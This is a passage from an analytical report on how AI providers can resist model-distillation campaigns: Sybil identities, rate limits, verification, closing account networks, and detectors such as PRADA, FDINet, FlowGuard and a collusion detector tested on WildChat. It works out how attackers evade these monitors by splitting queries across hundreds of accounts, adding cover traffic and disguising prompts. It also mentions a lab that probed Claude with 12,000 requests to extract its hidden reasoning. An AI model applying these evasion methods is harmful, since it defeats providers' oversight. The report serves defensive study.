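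Those who accept the accusations disagree about whether the gains from distillation last. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of models they copy. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation brought significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, an attacker may already have enough answers to improve its model when a provider stops the campaign halfway.

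## Choosing whom a limit counts, and verifying and closing accounts

Alibaba could continue from a second pool of accounts because a provider sees only the details entered to open an account, not who is behind it. A rate limit restricts whatever the provider counts, so its effect depends on how easily an attacker can get more of what is counted.

### Why one party can pose as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers hold copies of each other's files. Three copies protect a file only if the three computers belong to different people. Douceur proved that unless a trusted authority confirms that each identity belongs to a different party, a newcomer can present several identities, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

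Without such an authority, the network can require each newcomer to complete a task that uses up some resource, such as computing time. A party with ρ times the resources of the least-equipped newcomer it accepts can pass as ρ newcomers. The price of an account at an AI company works the same way. If a customer with $20 must be able to afford an account, an attacker with $100,000 can pass as 5,000 customers.

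The network also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise one party can pass repeatedly under different names by freeing its resources after each test. Companies admit customers one at a time, so they have to record which resources each newcomer used. OpenAI does this to enforce its limit of three accounts per phone number.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from gaining many identities. If q vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with q false identities can admit any number of others. If members check newcomers at different times, an attacker who has the resources for only one identity can present a different one to each group of q members. In a network of 1,000 members where q is 10, that makes 100 identities. A similar problem arises when several cloud platforms sell the same model and each accepts the attacker as a new customer.

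An AI company can act as the central authority that a peer-to-peer network lacks, but it still has to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Phone and card checks are much weaker, because they show only that a newcomer controls a phone number or a card. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account is therefore a limit per phone number or card, and an attacker can multiply it by buying more of them.

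### What a provider can count

| What the limit counts | What an attacker needs for another | Honest customers it groups together | Loss of privacy or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Nothing | Programs that share a key | None |
| Account | An email address, often a phone number | People who share a login | Small, but excludes people without a phone |
| Organisation | Another account, or a contract if the provider requires one | Separate teams in one company | Small |
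| Payment method | A virtual or stolen card | Staff who use a company card, families | Links use to a name, excludes people without a card |
| Network address | A proxy service | Offices, universities, businesses on the same cloud | Reveals rough location, hinders VPN users |
| Device | Another device, or software that imitates one | Users of shared computers | Requires the provider to recognise devices |
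| Verified person or company | Stolen documents, a hired person or a shell company | Independent branches of one company | Provider holds identity documents, some people have none |
| The whole service | Impossible | Everyone | No loss of privacy, but heavy use by one customer can block the rest |

A limit per key restricts someone who steals a key, though it does nothing against a dishonest customer. If a business gives each of its programs a separate key with a low cap, a thief who gets one key can use it only up to that cap. Keys leak often enough for criminals to search for them in bulk. Anthropic describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

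Network addresses are a poor unit for a limit. If 5,000 people at a university share one address and the limit is 1,000 queries a day per address, each of them gets one query every five days. An attacker who rents a thousand household connections, each with its own address, gets a million queries a day. Businesses usually call an API from rented cloud servers, so unrelated companies can also appear at neighbouring or reused addresses. Douceur's 2002 paper also warned against relying on addresses because somebody else allocates them and can change the rules. Its example was IPv6, the newer addressing system, which now commonly gives a single home connection billions of addresses. A provider can still use addresses as evidence that two accounts belong together.

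Counting devices works only for customers who use the provider's own app or website, since API requests come from servers. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, OpenAI began restricting how many paid ChatGPT subscriptions could share one device or one payment card around 2 November 2026. This should make buying subscriptions in bulk more expensive, but it would not affect API customers.

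A cap on the whole service is the only limit that an attacker can't avoid with more identities. It suits a small service with steady demand. If the 40 clinics in the earlier example send at most 50 scans a day each, the company could cap the total at 2,000, and a dozen false clinics would gain only the capacity that the real ones left unused. But the false clinics could also use up the cap and leave the real ones without service, so the company might prefer an alarm at 2,000 to a hard stop.

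A provider can apply limits to several identifiers at once, such as phone numbers and payment cards, so the attacker has to pay for a share of each per account. Suppose a phone number costs $0.26 and can verify three accounts, while a virtual card costs $5 (an assumed price) and can pay for two. Each account then costs about $2.59. But accounts that share a card are easy to link, and an attacker who wants a separate phone number and card for each account has to pay $5.26 per account.

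### Limits that rise over time

Google's waiting periods and Anthropic's Evaluation tier both give new customers less than established ones. This reduces what an account yields before the provider closes it. Under a flat limit, the yield is r × L, the daily limit times the number of days the account survives. When the limit changes with age, the yield is the sum of the limits for each day:

Y = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(L).

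The table compares a provider that allows every account 10,000 queries a day with one that allows 100 a day in an account's first week, 1,000 a day until day 30, and 10,000 a day after that. It shows how many queries one account yields and how many accounts an attacker uses up to collect a million queries.

| Account lifetime | Yield, flat limit | Yield, rising limit | Accounts needed, flat | Accounts needed, rising |
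|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 50,000 | 500 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 20 days | 200,000 | 13,700 | 5 | 73 |
| 60 days | 600,000 | 323,700 | 2 | 4 |

Starting accounts at a low limit helps little if the provider is slow to find the bad ones. At $20 an account, the rising limit increases the attacker's cost for accounts from $400 to $40,000 if the provider closes them after five days, but only from $40 to $80 if it takes 60 days.

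The calculation assumes that the attacker starts using an account on the day it opens. If the limit rises with age alone, the attacker can open accounts early and leave them idle, or buy old ones from a seller. The provider should therefore count only days on which the customer used and paid for the service. It can also watch the account on those days. If it had a 2% chance of catching an account on each day of use, it would close about 45% of an attacker's accounts before they reached the top limit on day 31.

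A spending requirement is weak by itself, especially when the attacker pays with a stolen card. A delay after the first payment, such as the 30 days Google requires for its highest tier, gives the card's owner time to see a monthly statement and dispute the charge.

Verification may be the fairest condition for a higher limit. Someone who sends a few dozen queries a day could then stay anonymous, and a company that needs 100,000 on its first day could show its registration documents instead of waiting for a higher limit.

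A starting limit of 100 queries a day would have affected the campaigns of 2026 unequally. Alibaba would have needed almost 30,000 new accounts to match its peak day, instead of about 3,500. But the limit wouldn't have slowed Moonshot's relay, whose accounts averaged six queries a day.

Resellers can also get around a rising limit more easily than other attackers, because their unrelated customers generate ordinary paid traffic that gives the accounts a respectable history as they age. A rising limit also makes established customers' keys more attractive to steal, so the provider needs to compare each customer's traffic with that customer's past traffic.

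### Asking suspicious customers for identification

Anthropic asks some customers to verify their identity after it notices suspicious activity, such as signs of resale or of use from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, including China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail to verify. In February it had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said attackers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

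If a provider checks only suspicious accounts, most customers never face a check. Suppose that 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to attackers, and that a signal flags 80% of these but also 0.5% of the honest accounts. The provider then makes about 9,000 checks. More than half are of honest customers, who lose some time and privacy but keep their accounts if they pass. If the provider instead closed every flagged account, almost 5,000 honest customers would lose theirs.

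In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three signals that a provider could use for this. The first is how much a customer uses compared with what their subscription costs. Someone who gets 50 million output tokens from a $200 monthly plan would have paid $2,000 for them at Fable 5.2's API price. That could be a team of developers sharing a login, or one programmer who leaves long jobs running overnight. The second is a new account that immediately uses as much as it is allowed. Most new customers test a service before they rely on it, but a business moving from a competitor may use it heavily from the start. The third is traffic on the scale of a large enterprise, which is most telling when the account belongs to an individual or a tiny company.

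An attacker can avoid all of these signals by using each account lightly, and the campaigns that sent a few queries per account per day would not have triggered them. But using only a tenth of a subscription's allowance makes each query ten times as expensive as it would be at full use. An attacker who increases use slowly is in effect under a rising limit, which the provider did not have to impose on honest customers.

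An identity check is still useful when attackers have stolen documents, though less so. If a set of documents costs d and passes a share s of the time, the check adds d/s to the cost of each account. The provider can also refuse the same documents after a ban, whereas the attacker can replace an email address for free. It is harder to stop a real person from passing the check and then handing over the account. Such people may not be difficult to find. The operators of the fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report recruited gig workers to make the live video calls that their AI personas couldn't, and paid them per call.

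A company can pass a check without lying and still hide who owns it. A certificate of registration would have shown only that MiniMax's shell company existed. To keep out Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, Anthropic has to find out who owns a customer as well as where it is registered. Checking ownership takes staff time, which a provider can justify for a contract worth thousands of dollars a month but hardly for a $5 purchase of credit.

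None of these checks stops an attacker who has stolen a key from a verified customer, because the customer's documents are genuine and will pass again. The provider does better to contact the customer through details already on file and cancel the key.

### Rules for resellers

OpenAI changed its rules for resellers on 20 November 2026. Anyone who wants to run a service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models must now be reviewed and approved first, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Companies that only build the models into a feature of their own app are exempt.

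The resellers behind the extraction campaigns were already breaking their providers' rules and are unlikely to apply for approval. The approval rule is still useful because OpenAI can close an unapproved reseller's account after showing that the account serves a dozen unrelated customers, which is much easier than proving that anyone trained a model on the answers.

An approved reseller could send the provider a code for each of its end users, so that the provider can limit them individually. But the provider would then rely on the reseller to vouch for their identities, a risk Douceur warned about, and a dishonest reseller can invent as many users as it needs. The provider would also have to cap the reseller's total queries, and perhaps audit a sample of the users.

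### Closing one account or the whole network

When a provider catches one account in a network, it can close that account immediately or look for the others first. This choice greatly affects how many queries the attacker can make. Suppose each account sends its limit of 1,000 queries a day, and the provider has a 1% chance of catching it on each day it is active. An account then lasts 100 days on average, so if the provider closes only the accounts it catches, N accounts send an average of N × 100,000 queries in total.

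If catching one account leads the provider to all the others, the whole network survives only until the first catch. The chance of that on any day is

1 − 0.99^N,

and the network lasts one divided by this number of days on average.

| Accounts in the network | Average days until the first catch | Queries collected, closed one at a time | Queries collected, closed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
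| 10 | 10.5 | 1,000,000 | 105,000 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 10,000,000 | 158,000 |

If a provider can perfectly link an attacker's accounts, spreading queries across them lets the attacker collect data faster but yields hardly any more of it. Each new account increases the daily query total, but it also raises the chance that the others are exposed.

Linking is never perfect, and attackers can run independent groups of accounts. Alibaba had at least two such groups. Ten groups of ten accounts that share nothing would collect a little over a million queries, almost as many as 100 linked accounts would collect in seven lifetimes. Each group needs its own cards, connections and habits, so a provider that closes whole networks forces an attacker to add independent groups, which cost more than extra accounts.

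Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to a specific organisation before acting, instead of banning them individually. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on the day its new rules took effect, includes investigations of coordinated campaigns. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI looks for connections between requests and between accounts, then acts against the whole group. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this way, and the number rose sharply in the summer. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the same statement, OpenAI's stated aim is for extractors to get less data, more slowly and at a higher price.

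The weekly number of closures doesn't show whether OpenAI is achieving that. A rise could mean better detection, more attackers, or the same attackers buying cheaper accounts. It would be better to measure how far suspicious traffic falls after a closure and how many days it takes to return.

Deciding when to close accounts is also difficult. If a provider waits until it has mapped the whole network, the queries continue, and at Alibaba's peak each day of waiting would have let through nearly 3 million exchanges. But closing accounts as it finds them shows the attacker which ones it can recognise. One attacking lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different way of drawing out its hidden reasoning, and then built a larger attack on the few that worked. A lab that careful could also compare the accounts it lost with those it kept.

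Closing a reseller's network cuts off all its customers, including those who had no part in extraction and may not have known the service was unauthorised. When an attacker uses stolen keys, closing the account also cuts off the customer they were stolen from.

### Wrongful closures and appeals

The more a provider relies on links between accounts, the more damage a false link does. Students who share an address, or freelancers who bought access from the same reseller, can lose their accounts because of what someone else did.

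On 8 November, 机器之心 collected complaints from social media users about a wave of account closures at OpenAI. Many of those affected had resold free API credit, shared a subscription or turned a subscription into an API for others. The complaints also often involved accounts registered in countries with lower prices, such as Turkey and Egypt, and accounts with student status. Some people said they had only used the service themselves, in one case to read research papers on the free version. We can't tell from these posts how often OpenAI closed accounts wrongly, because OpenAI had not confirmed or explained the closures at the time, and people who lose an account for breaking the rules have a reason to deny it. OpenAI's statement of 20 November also didn't include the share of legitimate requests that the company wrongly blocks.

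Customers appeal through a link in the closure email, but some said they never received that email. In an earlier case, OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored it after 11 days, adding that it had never prohibited reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). A hobbyist can probably wait 11 days, but a business whose product runs on the API can't, and even an individual may lose access to unfinished work for clients.

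A provider could reduce this harm by basing its response on how strongly accounts are linked. It might immediately close the accounts that sent extraction queries, while lowering the limits of accounts that merely share a card or an address with them and asking those customers to verify. Attackers could then extract little through the weakly linked accounts while staff decide whether to close them, and honest customers could keep working. The appeal process also needs protection from attackers, who can file thousands of automated complaints. Requiring the same documents as at verification would make filing them expensive.

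### Sharing evidence between companies

Each company sees only its own part of a campaign spread across several companies, so the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend correlating activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI also shares clues with other AI companies, and advises them to agree with their business partners on when to act against an account, because an attacker can otherwise move to the most lenient partner.

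Shared indicators work best when they identify things that attackers reuse, such as a server or a card. They work less well against a reseller with new household internet connections, and an indicator based on a stolen identity may lead another company to the victim of the theft. One company's false alarm could also lock a customer out of several services. Companies could reduce that risk by treating another company's indicator as a reason to check an account, but never as sufficient grounds to close it.

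Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared little about distillation through their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, because they weren't sure what antitrust rules allowed, according to an April Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article's author thinks narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, but expects cautious company lawyers to slow it down until the government confirms this. In 2014, US authorities declared that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote a protection into law the next year. The author's own organisation has asked for an equivalent statement on AI.

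### The White House memorandum and the bill on model theft

On 23 April 2026, the White House science office sent a memorandum on model extraction, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Michael Kratsios, who signed it, wrote that the extraction campaigns were "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

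In the memorandum, the administration promised to tell US companies which actors were involved and how they operated, to help companies coordinate, and to develop best practices with them. It also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of this requires providers to identify their customers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, called for specific accountability mechanisms and more attention to the link with advanced chips. The September advisory delivered some of the promised information. In June, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

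A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. A House committee approved it on 22 April, a week after its introduction. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the attackers with networks of fraudulent accounts. It would also create a public list of attackers and a voluntary, confidential channel for companies to report to the government. In November OpenAI said it supported legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign extractors.

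The part of the bill closest to a customer-identification rule concerns the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that US companies need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. The department would have to decide whether to add the attackers and some of the companies they own. Just Security expects listing to create a real screening burden for cloud providers, model platforms and API intermediaries that do business with the labs or their affiliates, and industry groups have objected to the cost. A provider would have to know which of its customers belong to a listed lab. It could find declared subsidiaries in a company register, but it would have to investigate to find a shell company that conceals its owner.

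## Detecting a campaign in which every account stays under its limit

A provider that cannot find out who owns an account can still examine how the account is used. Accounts in the same campaign sometimes share payment cards, servers or software, and Anthropic traced MiniMax's campaign partly through request metadata. If the accounts share no such details, the provider has to rely on the content and timing of the queries, and on which other accounts the queries move to when it slows some accounts down.

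### Judging one account at a time

Most published detectors keep a separate history for each client and test whether it looks like extraction. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the best known of these, designed to protect image classifiers. Attackers of the time often started from a few real images and altered them step by step, so many of their queries were nearly the same distance from an earlier query. The distances between an ordinary customer's images vary more and roughly follow a normal distribution.

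For each new image, PRADA finds the most similar earlier image that the same client sent and the model put in the same class, and records the distance between the two. It drops extreme values, then calculates how well the remaining distances fit a bell curve:

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²).

Here x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the n distances sorted by size, x̄ is their mean, and the a's are constants based on what a normal sample of size n would look like. W, the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, is close to 1 when the distances follow a normal distribution and lower when they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

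PRADA tests a client only after collecting more than 100 distances, because a handful can't show the shape of a distribution. Six values from an attacker could easily have come from a bell curve, and a detector that relied on so few would either miss attackers or flag many honest customers.

PRADA detected two attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms on simulated honest clients. It did less well with traffic signs, where one attack escaped detection at the threshold that produced no false alarms. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but would also have raised many false alarms for a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

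PRADA works only against certain kinds of queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), it hardly reacts to attacks that use natural or generated images, such as Knockoff Nets. It also works poorly on language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested it on text and found that it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

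Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker with a single account would have to send three to ten dummy queries for each useful one to escape PRADA. They acknowledged that an attacker could also avoid detection by dividing the queries among enough clients.

### 2,500 queries from one client and from 400

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, measured what happens when an attacker does this. They sent 2,500 queries to a digit classifier behind a version of PRADA that starts testing a client after 50 queries. For each test they report precision, the share of alarms that concern an attack query, and recall, the share of attack queries that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines the two:

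F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It reaches 100% only if the detector flags every attack query and nothing else.

| How the queries arrived | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| From 400 clients in turn | – | 0% | 0% |
| From 400 clients, with all histories pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with 99% cover traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

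Each of the 400 clients sent six or seven queries, too few for PRADA to run its test on any of them. The attacker could have kept every client below 50 queries with only 52 clients. At the same rate, a million queries would take about 20,400 accounts, roughly the size of the proxy network in Anthropic's February report. Most accounts in the 2026 campaigns sent far more than 50 queries, though. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 in the spring, which would have been enough for PRADA to run its test, but the test would have detected an account only if that account's queries looked unusual on their own.

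Pooling the clients' traffic gave PRADA a single history of 2,500 queries, in which the attack was easy to detect. The test favoured detection because the attack made up most of the pooled traffic. On a busy service, other customers' queries would dilute the attack without any effort by the attacker.

In the last row of the table, the pooled PRADA does no better than a detector that flags every query. If 1% of the traffic is an attack, flagging everything gives a precision of 1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or 2.0%. Schwarzer and colleagues' figures imply that the pooled PRADA flagged almost everything. With 99% cover traffic, the 2,500 attack queries were part of about 250,000. PRADA correctly flagged about 2,480 of the attack queries, and at a precision of 1% it must have raised about 248,000 alarms in total. It tests the whole query history, so once the pooled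 history looks abnormal, every further query sets off an alarm, whoever sent it.

This result is less bad for a provider that wants to know which accounts to close. The attacker's own 400 clients sent the cover traffic, so many of the alarms that Schwarzer and colleagues count as false would have pointed to the right accounts. The attacker also had to send 247,500 extra queries, which would cost $2,475 at one cent each. A reseller avoids that expense because its customers supply the cover traffic.

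### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues also pool traffic, but they compare it with a provider's past traffic instead of a bell curve. They turn each text query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and calculate how far a window of 1,500 queries lies from windows of ordinary traffic. In their tests, the detector caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10% and 59.0% when it was 5%, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows.

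This method also needs large windows of queries. In a smaller set of tests with a 5% attacker share, it detected the attack in 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. A pool of accounts fills a large window quickly even if each account sends few queries, but the provider cannot tell from an alarm which accounts are responsible.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose queries that resembled ordinary ones. At a 5% share, this cut detection from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but at 10% or more it made no difference. Choosing such queries also lowered the copied model's accuracy in judging the tone of film reviews from 76% to 67%.

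The low false-alarm rate depends on clean and stable reference traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of that traffic, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of clean windows. Khilar found that on real chat logs, where subjects change from week to week, the same kind of test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time with a threshold meant to allow 1%.

### Judging queries singly and clients in pairs

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich et al., 2026) screens each query without keeping a history of earlier ones. It uses a generative model trained on legitimate inputs to assign each new query a likelihood, a measure of how typical the query is, and blocks any query whose likelihood falls below a threshold. Because it does not use the sender's identity, dividing queries among more clients cannot affect which ones it blocks.

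Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINet*, use the protected model's own internal calculations. Each layer of an image classifier turns an image into a set of numbers. FDINet compares these numbers with those for typical training images of the class that the model chose. For layer l and typical image xⱼ, the distance is

I(l, j) = ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(xⱼ)‖.

With five layers and 100 typical images, each query yields 500 distances. A small classifier uses these distances to flag batches of 50 queries that look like extraction.

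FDINet also tests for collusion. Queries from the same attack tend to have similar distances, so for each pair of suspicious clients the detector compares their average distances. If a statistical test finds no significant difference, FDINet treats the two clients as colluding. In a simulation with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 colluded, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly.

Every client in that simulation sent 50,000 queries, whereas each account in an inconspicuous campaign would send few. The rule would probably fail with such small accounts, because a statistical test seldom finds a difference between two small samples, and FDINet would then treat unrelated clients as partners. Yao and colleagues' definition of the 91% also appears to cover only pairs of attacking clients, so the figure doesn't measure how often the test links honest ones. The test also had trouble separating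 two different attacks that drew on the same set of images.

Schwarzer and colleagues compared the three detectors on 200 attack queries and 200 ordinary ones, sent to a classifier of small photographs. The MAZE and DisGUIDE attacks both generate their own images. The table shows the share of attack queries each detector caught when one client sent them all and when 100 clients split them.

| Detector | MAZE, 1 client | MAZE, 100 clients | DisGUIDE, 1 client | DisGUIDE, 100 clients | False alarms |
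|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

FlowGuard's detection rate did not depend on the number of clients, as its design guarantees, but it would block one in six honest queries. In this test, where half of the queries were attacks, 85% of its alarms were correct. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic, about 5% of its alarms would be correct. For DisGUIDE, a different threshold could have removed nearly all the false alarms, because DisGUIDE's images scored lower than almost every ordinary image.

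FDINet's false-alarm rate was 53% in Schwarzer and colleagues' comparison, but at most about 4% in Yao and colleagues' own main tests. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each condition only once, so it is unclear whether FDINet is fragile or the comparison did not suit it.

Attackers who know the detector can evade it more often. When Yao and colleagues made the queries in an attack based on natural images resemble legitimate ones, FDINet's detection fell from about 80% to between 32% and 51% in the worst-affected test. Attackers who used dummy queries instead had to send 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. Schwarzer and colleagues did not test FlowGuard against attackers who adapt to it.

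Both detectors depend on extraction queries looking different from legitimate inputs. That difference is plausible for a traffic-sign classifier, which should receive only images of traffic signs, and for attacks that generate images from noise. It is less plausible for a general language model, which receives questions on every subject, because an attacker can send it real questions. Neither study tested a language model.

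### Looking for groups of accounts

Khilar tested whether a provider could find colluding accounts from the content of their queries alone, using WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The log identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, so Khilar treated each address as an account. Khilar designed and tuned the detectors on about a million English messages sent from 98,331 addresses between April 2023 and April 2024, then tested them once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks.

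In each simulated campaign, 50 colluding accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account averaged 33, about as many as a typical user sent in the same week. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged one account at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

Groups of ordinary users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. To limit false alarms to 1% of weeks, a provider has to set its threshold above the most coordinated ordinary group in the other 99%. It can then detect a campaign only if the campaign looks more coordinated than that group. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

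The barrier depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. The provider has to keep measuring because the barrier changes over time. By one of Khilar's measures, ordinary accounts were about twice as coordinated in the later weeks as in the earlier ones.

The best detector summarises each account by a vector y, which records how the subjects of its queries that week differ from those of all users in the previous four weeks. For every two accounts a and b, it calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

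R(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|).

The value is close to 1 if both accounts deviate from normal traffic in the same direction, and close to 0 if their deviations have nothing in common. The detector then finds the group of accounts that are most similar by this measure and compares the group's score with the scores of such groups in past weeks.

An earlier version gave more weight to the accounts that deviate most, which have the longest vectors. Cover traffic defeats that version, because adding ordinary messages to an account shortens its vector. The added messages change the vector's direction much less, so dividing by the vectors' lengths recovers part of the signal. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm in the 17 later weeks.

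| Traffic in the week | Weighted by size | By direction only |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of mathematics problems | 86% | 100% |
| The same with half cover traffic | 0% | 50–57% |
| Campaign of real users' prompts, half of them mathematics | 0% | 4% |
| Honest benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Honest benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% |

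These figures come from samples of each week's accounts. With a different embedding model, the direction-only detector caught 89% of the campaigns with cover traffic, and when run on whole weeks of 260 to 469 accounts, it caught 96%. Seventeen weeks are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% precisely. But the single test on new data deserves more trust than results from weeks used to tune a detector, and Khilar also published the 74 of 184 predictions that proved wrong.

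### Honest benchmarks and small shares

The benchmark rows show that the detector responds to any group of accounts that concentrates on an unusual subject. A customer who splits a standard set of mathematics questions among ten accounts to compare models looks the same to the detector as someone collecting training data. In the earlier weeks, campaigns with human-written problems set off the alarm even more often than those with machine-generated problems. Benchmarks that cover many subjects set it off in only 2% to 7% of weeks. A provider therefore has to treat an alarm as a reason for staff to review the accounts, and could ask customers to announce large evaluations in advance.

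A more serious limitation is that colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in most of Khilar's tests, far more than a real provider would see. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. On a service with a million active accounts, even the 25,000 that Alibaba used would make up only 2.5%.

At small shares, the detector selects the wrong groups of accounts. When Khilar scored the colluding accounts directly with the earlier version's formula, they still exceeded the alarm threshold in populations of up to 10,000.

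A short calculation shows how much depends on knowing where to look. In Khilar's logs, about 1.5% of ordinary messages concern the kind of mathematics the attacker wants. If a share c of a campaign's queries does so and the ordinary share is p, each query supplies on average

d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

units of evidence. For c = 50%, that is about 1.4. A monitor with a false-alarm rate α needs about ln(1/α) units, which is 4.6 when α is 1%. Someone who already suspected the right accounts could thus, in theory, recognise the campaign from three or four queries, although the real detectors almost always missed it.

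Detecting the campaign takes a certain number of queries, however many days they are spread over. If a lower rate limit halves the campaign's speed, the evidence also arrives half as fast, so the attacker has collected the same amount of data by the time the campaign is detected. The lower limit gives staff more time to respond but doesn't make each query stronger evidence of an attack.

A few accounts identified through cards or servers are therefore very useful for finding the rest of a campaign. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full set in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. That test assumed that the campaign's size was known and the threshold was ideal, so a provider should expect to find a somewhat smaller share.

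A detector that learns from past traffic can come to treat an attacker's queries as normal. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks Khilar used for calibration, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar advises providers to keep an older, fixed reference beside the current one. In an earlier test with another detector, this raised detection from 12% to 44% but caused false alarms in about 5% of cases.

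### What escaping detection costs the attacker

An attacker who avoids every detector may not gain much. Khilar compared how much each campaign improved SmolLM2, the small student model trained on the answers to learn school mathematics. The campaign made of real users' prompts, which the detectors almost always missed, produced 21% of the gain from an undisguised campaign. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector used mathematics problems rewritten in the style of real users, and produced 42% of that gain.

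Khilar's attacker had little material to use because only about 8% of the rewritten problems got past a classifier trying to tell them from real messages. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, very weak by the standards of late 2026, rewrote the problems, and a better one might well produce more that pass. The 42% figure also comes from SmolLM2 alone, and disguise caused no measurable loss when a student model already had the skill.

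### Why relays may be undetectable from their queries

A relay, such as the one Moonshot ran with about six queries per account per day, has no shortage of realistic prompts because real users write them. Khilar's argument about ordinary groups then becomes a limit on every possible detector. Suppose that ordinary accounts behaving exactly like the campaign's accounts appear in a share π of weeks. A detector that reacts to the campaign has to react to them equally often. If its false-alarm rate is at most α, the chance that it catches the campaign is at most

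α / π.

If the false-alarm rate α is 1% and such groups are present in one week out of ten, no analysis of the queries can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. If the groups are present every week, that maximum falls to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

Khilar did not simulate a relay, so it is unknown whether real ones match ordinary users so closely. An account that carries several people's conversations may switch subjects and languages more often than a single person would. DeepSeek forwarded only some requests, and that selection could also leave a pattern. Outside researchers don't have records of closed relay accounts, but a provider could look for both signs in its own.

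### Throttling a suspected group at random

Khilar also proposes using the rate limit to run an experiment. At the start of each week, the provider tosses a coin to decide whether to throttle (slow down) a suspected group of accounts, then watches other accounts that resemble the group. If one operator controls both, work that the throttled accounts can't do may move to the others. Unrelated customers have no reason to send more queries in the throttled weeks than in other weeks, because those weeks are chosen at random.

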